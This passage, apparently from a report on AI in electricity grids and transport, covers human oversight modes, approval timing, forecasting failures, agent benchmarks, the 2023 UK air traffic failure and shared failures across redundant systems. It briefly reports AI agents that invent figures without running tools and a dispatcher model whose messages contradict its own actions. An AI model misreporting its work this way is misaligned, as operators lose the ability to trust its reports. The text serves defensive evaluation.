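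According to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*, PJM and the utility Duke Energy also use AI in planning, to speed up parts of the process of connecting new power sources. This is a relatively safe place to start because engineers can check the results before anyone builds or switches on anything.

Several widely discussed systems are at an earlier stage. EPRI (2026) has opened a control-room assistant, aLLarMa, for testing. Operators ask it questions in plain English, and it helps them sort urgent alarms from minor ones. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a prototype that lets AI agents run grid simulations and summarise the results under human oversight. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support grid operators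 in real time through the Genesis Mission programme.

AI already acts alone on the roads, where Waymo's taxis carry passengers in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. The familiar examples of machine authority in aviation and rail follow rules that engineers wrote. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, and many trains brake automatically if they pass a stop signal. These systems show how to divide authority between people and machines, but they provide no evidence about the reliability of learned models. Sharma and Pursiainen describe robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams as a typical application in the water sector, without naming a deployment.

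| System | Status | Authority | Likely consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO's outage review | Working | Recommends | Moderate: a badly timed outage could leave an area short of power |
| Equipment inspection at US utilities | Working | Informs | Usually low, but high if it misses a dangerous fault |
| Connection work at PJM and Duke Energy | Working, for parts of the process | Supports planners | Low at first, as there is time to correct it |
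| EPRI's alarm assistant | Open for testing | Informs | High if an operator relies on it in an emergency |
| Agents that run grid simulations | Prototype | Acts alone inside a simulation | Low until someone uses the results |
| Genesis Mission grid tools | Funding announced | Intended to support operators | Depends on the tool |
| Driverless taxis | Working | Acts alone within limits | High: injury or death |
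| Aircraft collision avoidance | Working, no AI | Tells the pilots what to do | Very high |
| Automatic train braking | Working, no AI | Acts alone within limits | Very high if it fails to brake |
| Water inspection robots | Typical use | Moves under supervision, informs about defects | Low to high, depending on the defect |

None of the electricity systems listed here that are in regular use lets AI operate grid equipment without a person. The list is not exhaustive, and an industrial controller with a small built-in model would probably not make the news.

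Poor records may be holding some utilities back. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) cites an expert who believes that few utilities could work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Operators who cannot explain an AI system's earlier actions have little basis for approving new ones.

### What the cyber agencies advise

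The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary and sets out four principles. Operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes.

Its table lists ten risks: cyberattack, poor data, model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), decisions that are hard to explain, alarms that overload operators, regulatory compliance, dependence on AI, trouble connecting it to older equipment, added complexity, and unreliability. The agencies do not rank these risks, whose importance varies with how much authority the AI has. Overload is worst where the AI recommends or asks for approval, because someone must attend to each output. Giving the AI more authority relieves the overload but makes unreliability more dangerous. Dependence on AI, including the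 loss of manual skills, can develop at any level of authority.

The agencies' strongest statement concerns unreliability. They write that AI can invent plausible but false information, so AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release. This does not rule out all AI near machinery, since they list small predictive models inside industrial controllers among the established and potential uses, including for keeping equipment in a known safe state.

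For control in general, they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. The word "limit" allows exceptions. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points where the system must wait for a person. They also want operators to set a minimum performance level below which the system returns to non-AI control. They provide no failure rates or test results, so operators can use the guidance as expert advice on design but not to estimate how often a given model will go wrong.

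CISA (2026) announced on 1 May that it and five other agencies had released joint guidance specifically on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is addressed to critical infrastructure as well as government and industry. TechInformed reports that the agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise starting with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. At the waterworks, an agent could begin by drafting the monthly maintenance schedule, with no login for the chlorine controller.

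### The case for faster automatic action

Waiting for a person also carries risks. Stewart and colleagues argue that people working manually can become a bottleneck in an emergency, make more mistakes when overloaded, and respond too late. The American Public Power Association reports on a white paper that makes a similar point about control rooms, where operators need ever more attention, knowledge and abstract reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, favours the modest remedy of using machine learning to give operators recommendations so that they can decide faster.

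Waiting for a person to act on an AI's recommendation is sometimes too slow, as in wildfire prevention. When forecasters expect high winds in a drought, a Californian utility may shut off lines in advance to avoid starting a fire. The utility needs a person to make this decision, weighing the fire risk against the harm to people who lose power, and there are usually hours to do so. But if a line breaks and starts to fall, the utility needs a machine to cut the current almost at once. Stewart and colleagues name this as a task that cannot tolerate delay.

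The need for speed is a reason to automate, but not necessarily to use AI. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment when a measurement crosses a set limit, did this kind of work long before machine learning. CISA advises operators to ask whether an established technology would meet the need before they choose AI. A learned model might still be worth using if it could distinguish real faults from harmless disturbances better than a fixed limit does, which operators can test.

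Stewart and colleagues also rated the harm from not adopting AI as high for fault detection, moderate for outage management and autonomous grid control, and low for predictive maintenance. Autonomous control has the worst consequences if the AI fails, yet a utility that does without it faces only moderate harm. Fault detection therefore looks like a better place to begin than autonomous control, though both sets of ratings are the researchers' own estimates.

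### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen propose four ways to combine AI with human oversight. Their paper is about embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot or vehicle, but they apply all four to infrastructure generally.

One proposal matches four levels of human control to different tasks. In the fully automated mode, the AI acts without routine human involvement. The proposed use is balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, provided that built-in safeguards keep the system safe. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can take over. This mode is proposed for predictive maintenance and steady operation. With a human in the loop, the AI waits for a person's approval before acting, as when a utility restores service after a failure. With a human in command, people set the goals, safety limits and rules for escalation, and the AI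 works within them. This mode is recommended for crises and disaster recovery.

In the fully automated mode, the AI acts alone within limits. In the on-the-loop mode it acts unless a person stops it, and in the in-the-loop mode it acts only after a person approves. Human-in-command is more useful as a requirement for every AI component than as an alternative to the other three modes, because someone has to set the limits whichever mode is in use. Even the fully automated mode depends on "predefined safety constraints", which a person has to define. The scheme also has no separate category for AI that only informs or recommends, as most AI already working in electricity systems does.

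For transport, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend supervision in routine operation and a human in the loop or in command in emergencies. The recommendation for emergencies is too broad for road vehicles. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres in 2.2 seconds, so a person has no time to approve braking when a child runs into the road. After a crash, a person can decide whether the car should drive on. Because a single emergency can include both decisions that can wait for a person and decisions that can't, an operator has to choose a mode for each action.

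The paper is closer to CISA's guidance than it may appear. CISA tells operators to limit control without a human in the loop, and Sharma and Pursiainen would allow such control for tasks that are low-risk or that people are physically too slow to do. They note that EU law does not forbid fully automated operation either. But they offer no experiments, and they list response time as a factor to consider without saying how to calculate whether a person is too slow.

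### Working out whether a person has time

A simple sum can settle that question. Human approval is a real safeguard only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm),

where *t*(harm) is the time from the start of the problem to the last moment at which the action would still help. The time to notice includes any delay in the sensors, the network and the AI itself.

In the invented heatwave, the day-ahead forecast appears at 16:00 and predicts demand of 9,000 megawatts for 18:00 the next day, based on a temperature that is too low. The reserve power station needs eight hours to start, so the mistake must be corrected by 10:00 the next day, 18 hours after the forecast appears. A reviewer sees within half an hour that another weather service expects a hotter day, spends an hour comparing the two forecasts, takes half an hour to agree on a higher figure with a manager,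 and needs an hour to rerun the scheduling program and call the station.

Now suppose that a 600-megawatt power station on the same grid fails without warning. The grid runs at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles of current a second. When supply falls short of demand, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. At 49 hertz, relays start disconnecting customers to prevent a wider collapse. An AI component could avoid the disconnections by ordering large batteries to discharge, but the operator requires a person to approve the order.

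The time available follows from the energy stored in the spinning generators. At first the frequency falls by

*f* × *P* / (2 × *E*) hertz per second,

where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the missing power and *E* is the stored energy. Suppose that *E* is 40,000 megawatt-seconds, enough to supply 10,000 megawatts for four seconds. The frequency then falls by 50 × 600 / 80,000, or 0.375 hertz per second, and reaches 49 hertz after about 2.7 seconds.

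| Step | Day-ahead forecast | Sudden loss of a power station |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 minutes | 1 second |
| Understand | 60 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Decide | 30 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Act | 60 minutes | 1 second |
| Total | 3 hours | 8 seconds |
| Time before harm | 18 hours | 2.7 seconds |
| Margin | 15 hours to spare | 5.3 seconds too late |

The human times are illustrative, and those for the lost power station are generous. They assume fast sensors and an operator who is already looking at the right screen and understands a major failure in four seconds. Stewart and colleagues give a rate of 30 readings a second for the fastest grid sensors but only one every four seconds for ordinary control-room data, so the whole 2.7 seconds could pass before anything appears on the screen. In practice, other generators respond automatically and slow the fall. If they halved its speed, the operator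 would have 5.3 seconds, which is still not enough.

Requiring approval here can go wrong in two ways. If the operator takes the time to understand the request, customers will have lost power before it is approved. The order may then do harm, because if the relays have already disconnected 600 megawatts of demand, adding 600 megawatts from the batteries will push the frequency too high. If the operator approves at once, the order might just meet the deadline, but the operator won't have understood it, so the approval step adds delay without providing a check.

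Switching to a rule that the AI acts unless a person stops it does not help, because stopping the batteries in time takes the same four steps. In practice, the AI would still be acting alone. That could be worse than openly giving it the authority, because managers who believe a person checks every order may see less need for strict limits and thorough tests.

The operator must choose between leaving the response to conventional automation and letting the AI act alone within limits. Either way, people make their decisions beforehand. They might allow the AI to discharge up to 600 megawatts for up to ten minutes, and only when two independent sensors show the frequency falling. A conventional controller would enforce these rules. Whichever system responds must also act in time. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a battery that should respond within one second but whose data takes five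 seconds to arrive. The data would need a shorter route, because a faster model would not remove that delay.

The comfortable margin for the forecast covers only a single decision. At CAISO, 40 hours for about 700 requests leaves less than three and a half minutes each. Reviewers would need more than eight hours to spend one minute on each of the 500 requests that the agents check overnight. An operator who requires approval for every item should multiply the review time per item by the number of items and compare the total with the staff's working hours. If the total exceeds those hours, people can approve the cases with the worst consequences and check a sample of the others.

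The AI's authority can also change during a single event. Once the frequency is stable again, someone has to reconnect the customers who lost power, but reconnecting them too early could make the frequency fall again. A decision can now take several minutes, so the AI can propose an order for reconnecting districts while a person checks each step before it happens.

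## Find where the AI component fails

Limiting what an AI component is allowed to do reduces the harm from its mistakes, but the operator still has to notice them, which is hard when a wrong forecast looks like a correct one. These mistakes have several causes, and a check that catches mistakes from one cause can miss those from another.

### Faulty and late data

Suppose a temperature feed stops updating at 11 in the morning, when it is 28 degrees, and the program that collects the data keeps reusing that value. The demand model then correctly calculates the evening's demand for a 28-degree day, but by evening it is 36 degrees outside. The error is hard to spot because the forecast still appears on screen as a smooth curve much like last week's.

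In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) gave an AI weather model from the chip company NVIDIA random numbers in place of the current state of the atmosphere. Within 84 hours of simulated weather, the model was producing smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure. The fault was visible in two other outputs, since the surface-pressure map was still mostly noise and some humidity values were below zero. In a milder test, adding a little random noise to real data hardly changed the hurricane's predicted track. Noise that pushed the values in one direction made the forecasts break down within a few steps, a failure that is easier to see.

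Missing data does less damage if the developers planned for it. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes an AI model whose accuracy barely changed when its developers withheld 30 percent of its weather stations, and fell only modestly when they withheld half. In *HealDA* (2026), long gaps in satellite data raised the errors for most variables by 5 to 10 percent. HealDA's developers enter a zero for each missing reading and mark it as missing. A pipeline that enters the zero without the marker gives the model a false reading.

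The main check should therefore be on the data before it reaches the model. A conventional program can reject a reading that is too old, has not changed for an hour, lies outside physical limits or differs too much from a neighbouring sensor's. Output checks also help if they cover every variable, since anyone who looked only at the sea-level pressure maps would have accepted the output. These checks are weaker against deliberate corruption, because an attacker can choose believable values.

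### AI weather forecasts and record-breaking weather

Even when every reading is correct, distribution shift can give a model inputs unlike its training data. Record-breaking weather is a good test because, by definition, it falls outside the range of past observations.

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement of air and heat. AI weather models are trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change, and can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics chip. Many of the leading AI models were trained on the same data, ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A grid operator in Australia and a railway in Germany can therefore depend on models trained on much the same data, even if they buy their forecasts from different companies.

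In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on the weather of 2020, using ECMWF's high-resolution physics model, HRES, as the baseline. They picked out every case in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month, because the training data covered those years. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

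Across all weather, all three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES, and all but Pangu-Weather forecast temperature more accurately. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events as one another.

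Part of the explanation is that developers trained these models to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of 36 degrees tomorrow and a 30 percent chance of 42. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 37.8, which matches neither outcome. HRES calculates one possible course of the weather, so it may well forecast 42.

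*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing an average with a single possible outcome is unfair. It instead compares ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. The paper tests two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. It also tests them against a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely use the raw output.

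| | Physics ensemble | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on all temperatures, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% lower | 17% lower | 25% lower |
| Error in the predicted chance of record heat, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% lower | 21% lower | 24% lower |
| Share of heat records above every forecast in the set | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Heat records that occurred for every 100 forecast | 148 | 72 | About 95 | 97 |

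In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature rose above every forecast in the physics ensemble, even the ones made 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one. The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as the AI ensembles did, but it predicted too many records.

The size of the AI's lead depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. ECMWF's operational data contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble predicted records better at some forecast lengths. Against data from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles led again, but by only 7 to 10 percent in forecasts three days ahead, and about half of the stations' records were higher than every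 AI forecast. The study covers only temperature in a single year.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, re-examined the three models that Zhang and colleagues had tested. They used a statistical adjustment to turn each single forecast from these models and from HRES into a range of probabilities. After this adjustment, GraphCast and Fuxi gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even at record levels, for temperature, wind, rain and air pressure. The raw AI forecasts were apparently too mild but still held useful information about the coming extreme. However, they fitted the adjustment to outcomes from the same year, which no forecaster has in advance, so users could not have obtained these results at the time.

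For heat, the evidence now favours AI ensembles over an uncorrected physics ensemble, but it does not support relying on a single raw AI temperature forecast in a demand model on a record day. The evidence on storms is less settled. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports that operational AI ensembles outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by more near tropical cyclones than elsewhere, but their storm strengths stayed close to ERA5's, even after further training on more detailed data. Damage rises sharply with wind speed (*Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, 2026), so a forecast that slightly understates the wind can leave a utility with far too few repair crews.

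In operation, distribution shift appears as forecast errors in the same direction on the most extreme days. Operators can check for it beforehand by scoring the model separately on past extremes. On the day, a simple program can warn staff when inputs fall outside the range of the training data. Staff can also run a physics-based forecast alongside the AI one and treat disagreement between the two as a second warning.

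### Gradual drift

Drift develops slowly, without an unusual day to draw attention to it. In the Texas data used by *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026), electricity demand grew by about 1.7 percent a year from 2018 to 2025. If a model had learned the level of demand at the end of 2022 and nobody had updated it, its forecasts three years later would be about 5 percent too low, or roughly 2,500 megawatts when demand reached 50,000 megawatts. Models that also use recent meter readings, as AEMO's does, would correct some of this error.

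With drift, errors that used to fall on both sides of zero gradually move to one side. Averaging the errors each month with their plus and minus signs reveals this shift sooner than averaging only their sizes. Even the signed average takes time. If daily errors vary by about 2 percent, a 30-day average still varies by about 0.4 percent, so a drift of 1.7 percent a year takes about six months to stand out.

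Regular retraining, or a model that updates itself as new data arrives, can keep up with slow growth in electricity demand but isn't much help in a sudden heatwave. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) notes that many methods for forecasting rare events need substantial retraining, or data from the new conditions, which an operator may not have in time.

### A training goal that leaves out the reserve

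A model can also do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still put the grid at risk. Suppose demand is 50,000 megawatts and the operator keeps 3,000 megawatts in reserve. A vendor offers a new forecasting model that cuts the average error from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. But on one unusually hot day a year, the new forecast is 8 percent too low, a 4,000-megawatt shortfall that exceeds the reserve. The old forecast would have been 5 percent too low, a 2,500-megawatt shortfall that the reserve could cover.

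| | Old forecaster | New forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1,000 MW | 750 MW |
| Shortfall on the hot day | 2,500 MW | 4,000 MW |
| Result with 3,000 MW in reserve | 500 MW to spare | 1,000 MW short |

The new forecaster has the lower average error, but it is the only one that leaves customers without power. This failure barely affects the yearly average because it happens on the hot day, which is one of 365. The extra three percentage points of error that day raise the average by less than 0.01 points.

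The missing constraint is the size of the reserve. A miss of 2,900 megawatts is expensive, but a miss of 3,100 means cutting people off, and a score based on average error treats the two as nearly the same. The operator could add a penalty for every megawatt beyond the reserve:

score = average of [ |*e*| + *k* × max(0, *e* − 3,000) ],

where *e* is demand minus forecast and *k* is the extra weight on a shortage. A lower score is better. The new forecaster gains 250 megawatts a day on average, or 91,250 over the year, and loses 1,000 × *k* on the hot day. The old one therefore wins only if *k* is more than about 91. Managers may disagree about the right weight, but choosing a forecaster by average error sets it to zero.

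The operator could still use the new forecaster all year and hold at least 1,000 megawatts more in reserve whenever the weather forecast goes beyond the temperatures in the training data. It can find the problem by replaying past extreme days and counting how often each forecaster's error would have exceeded the reserve.

Written instructions can leave out a constraint or put it in the wrong place. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) tested four AI agents on grid-planning tasks and reported encouraging results overall. In one task, however, the agents put low cost ahead of finding a workable solution because the prompt listed cost first. Any power engineer would know that having no workable solution can mean a blackout.

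Simulating each action before taking it catches many errors of this kind, whatever produced them. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) tested a conventional optimiser, with no AI, on a simulated grid. Used alone, the optimiser completed only 70 of 764 scenarios, mostly because it ordered changes that the generators could not make. A larger controller that simulated the optimiser's proposals before using them failed that way seven times.

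### Invented output from language models

A language model can produce a technical figure without calculating it. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent for studying new grid connections. When asked how much load one point on a test network could take, the agent answered about 127 megawatts without running the tool that calculates the limit. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. The agent's figure looks plausible, so an engineer would have little reason to doubt it. Checking the tool log would have revealed the problem at once, because the log contained no calculation. Operators can automate this check and block any figure that does not match a tool result from the same session.

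Misleading input can lead an AI model to invent content. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines four incidents in which an agent in everyday use made things up. Each time, the surrounding software had given the model misleading text, such as error logs or old alerts, and the model turned it into a confident account. Labelling each item with its source and age, and removing expired alerts, works better than telling the model to be careful.

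Errors can also pass from one AI component to another. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a simulated grid in which a forecasting model sends demand forecasts to a small language model that acts as dispatcher. Only 0.46 percent of the forecaster's individual demand figures were outside the permitted error, but 17.3 percent of its messages contained at least one such figure. The dispatcher sent a false message in 0.38 percent of steps, usually by stating a total cut in generation that did not match its own action. More than a third of the false messages passed on a forecasting error. At one step every 15 minutes, the dispatcher would send one about every three days, which is rare enough that staff could stop checking for false messages.

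Different kinds of fabricated answers need different checks. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of test questions about power systems, accepts numerical operating values within 2 percent of the reference and compares claimed connections with the real network map. It also tests whether a model can detect when it has too little information to answer. An operator could test for this by occasionally asking the model about equipment that does not exist.

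### Language models and agents on operations tasks

Grid operators need to know which pairs of power lines would cause the worst overloads if both failed. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to four language models on a simulated network. The network's 46 lines make 1,035 possible pairs, and each model could test 80 of them before submitting the 20 it considered worst. The paper repeated the task with eight patterns of supply and demand.

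OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of the 20 worst pairs on average. Random testing found 8 percent, and simply testing the pairs whose lines were already carrying the most power found 52 percent. GPT-5.5 had access to a tool that ranked the pairs this way, so it would have done better by working down the list. Its results also varied widely from one pattern to another.

The other three models did worse, for different reasons. Qwen3.5 tested the top of another, less useful ranking. Mistral-Nemo stopped after an average of 28 tests, and Command-R found some dangerous pairs but usually failed to submit them. None of the four tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for it. The simulation left out voltage problems, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best current agents would perform. Any operator can still run the same comparison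 with a simple rule before buying an agent.

Agents do much better on small, well-defined problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) set 41 kinds of engineering task, such as choosing protection settings, and used a program to check the physics of each answer. An agent running GPT-5.5 scored 0.973 out of 1 on the published tasks and 0.995 on new versions of them. Cheaper models, which a utility might prefer because it can run some of them on its own computers, scored between 0.44 and 0.93, depending partly on the software around them. One of their answers gave a fault current a thousand times too small, and others violated the charging limits of batteries. In *PowerDAG* (2026), GPT-5.5, with software supervising its use of tools, correctly answered 98 percent of 150 queries about local grids.

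The checking program can be wrong too. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents named the same faulty section of line, and the program marked them wrong. The agents were right, and the program had a bug that its self-tests could not find.

Success rates fall as the problem grows. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) reports that an agent repaired 17 of 39 simulated grid failures. The agent fixed 61.5 percent of failures on a network with 14 connection points but only 23.1 percent on one with 57. The researchers recalculated the state of the grid after each attempt, so the agent got no credit for claiming a repair it had not made.

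*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using 300 questions about the artificial records of 761 devices. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 85 to 89 percent of the questions about one device completely right, but only 48.7 percent of those that compared several. Kimi-K3 retrieved about two-thirds of the evidence for the comparisons but got only 2.7 percent right, so most of its failures came in the calculations and the final comparison. A utility that tests an agent only on questions about single transformers will therefore learn little about how well it ranks many of them.

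In transport, *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, 72.6 percent of runs, and it succeeded in all three runs on 53.4 percent of tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly across tasks, it would have done so on only about 38 percent. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain procedures. Operators can identify these through repeated trials and avoid assigning them to the agent.

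Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models answer a pilot's 36 recorded messages from a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, and compared their answers with the human controller's. The models reliably sounded like controllers but fell short on the content of the instructions. In one case, a model had begun to acknowledge every message and answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and sent the pilot to another control tower. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right instruction and the right radio frequency.

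An average score can hide dangerous errors because most of the words in a message are routine. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) found that models often identified the type of instruction correctly but got the runway or the limits on an aircraft's movement wrong. Their scores dropped sharply when dangerous mistakes counted more, and fell much further when the models worked from speech. A test for a control room should therefore score the runway number separately from the rest of the message.

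## Look for shared failures and cascades

Once operators know how a component can fail, they usually add a backup, but it helps only if it keeps working when the main component fails. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, lost its main flight planning system and the backup within seconds of each other.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the whole failure to one valid flight plan. The software had no AI component.

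Airlines file a plan for each flight that lists the waypoints, or named points, on its route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, converts each plan to a common format, adds more waypoints and sends the result to the countries that need it. In Britain, a message-handling system passes the plan to a program called FPRSA-R, which identifies the part of the route in UK airspace and sends the details on towards the controllers' screens.

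At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, FPRSA-R received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. The program accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, so the program rejected both. The third was Deauville in northern France, which has the code DVL. The original plan also contained a DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours earlier. The program treated the two as the same place and put the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

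Because such a route is impossible, FPRSA-R raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep corrupt data away from controllers. The backup took over immediately, but it ran the same software on the same hardware and received the same plan. It stopped too, and both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

Staff now had to enter flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while FPRSA-R typically processed about 800 an hour at busy times. Controllers still had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed speed, height or route. From 11:00, NATS and Eurocontrol restricted flights through UK airspace to 360 an hour, and by 13:00 they had cut the limit to 30.

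Finding the cause took more than four hours. The engineer on site tried restarting the software. A specialist on call at home tried to fix the problem remotely, then needed an hour and a half to reach the building. NATS contacted its design expert at 11:53 and held its first call with the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39. According to NATS, the error log recorded when the error occurred but not which flight plan was responsible.

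The connection between the two systems made the fault harder to clear. The message-handling system removed a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R had finished processing it, so each time engineers reconnected the systems, the same plan went through and FPRSA-R stopped again. Both programs were working as designed. NATS's engineers knew each program in detail, but the manufacturer's engineers better understood how they interacted. The manufacturer's engineers estimate they found a solution within 30 minutes of the call. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27 by the panel's timeline, or 14:32 by NATS's, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

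By then, many aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, so the disruption continued for days after the software was working. The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that it affected more than 700,000 people. Airlines cancelled flights for about 300,000 of them, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. The panel puts the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Shutting down protected the aircraft, and nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result. About three-quarters of the planned flights still operated.

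NATS's investigators wrote that frequent changes made it "effectively impossible" to keep an up-to-date map of all its systems, and they classed this as a minor finding. The panel disagreed here too and considered it a major one. Even a partial map could have helped if it had shown what the message-handling system does with a plan that FPRSA-R never finishes processing.

### How much a second system adds

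When two systems do the same job, engineers call each one a "channel". Suppose each channel fails once in every 1,000 demands, where a demand is a time the operator needs it. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in every million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

In practice, some failures have a cause that affects both channels. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails and *β* is the share of its failures that come from a common cause, the chance that both fail is

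*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table gives the results when *p* is one in 1,000. The last column assumes that a common cause disables all three channels.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
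| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If just 10 percent of failures have a common cause, a double failure is a hundred times more likely than you would expect from multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities. Adding a third channel then improves reliability very little. Cutting the shared portion to 1 percent makes a double failure about nine times less likely, so the operator should look for common causes before paying for more channels.

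FPRSA-R belongs in different rows of the table for different kinds of failure. The main system and the backup had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, so the backup was probably good protection against a power cut or a fire. But it gave no protection against a software fault set off by a particular flight plan, because both systems ran the same software. An assessor needs a separate estimate for each kind of failure, because a backup that has survived ten power cuts may still be useless against a bad input.

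Past reliability can also be misleading. FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans in almost five years before this one stopped it. If software faults in the two systems had been independent and equally rare, both would have stopped on the same plan about once every 70 million years. A rate estimated from one failure is very uncertain, but even if it were far off, the interval would still be so long that independence would be hard to believe.

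An operator can estimate the shared portion of failures by running both channels on the same past cases. In 100,000 cases, each channel would fail about 100 times. Independent channels would probably never fail on the same case, but if 10 percent of failures had a common cause, both would fail together about ten times. With only 1,000 cases, each channel would fail about once, which is too few failures to estimate the overlap. Few operators have 100,000 examples of extreme weather or major equipment faults. Where they can't measure the overlap, they should assume that channels with the same software or data will fail together.

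### Mistakes that AI models share

Installing the same AI model twice repeats the FPRSA-R arrangement. The second copy protects the operator if a computer breaks, but an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. Two copies of a language model will usually share a misunderstanding, even though they may word their answers differently.

Organisations can also share a weakness without knowing it. In *SoK*, a review of the security of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write that a compromise anywhere in the AI supply chain, from training data to update channels, can create common-mode risk across otherwise independent organisations. Rival vendors that build on the same general-purpose model are one example. The review offers a conceptual framework and does not measure how common such arrangements are.

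This concern predates the current generation of AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability* summarises a 2021 paper on farming, fish farming and forestry, which argued that concentrating environmental analysis in a few AI companies makes it easier for a small disturbance to spread and cause great harm. Dependence on a few suppliers could create the same problem in electricity and transport, though these sectors differ from farming in many ways.

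Choosing models from different companies does not rule out shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models on two public collections of test results and a job application screening task. On one of the collections, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

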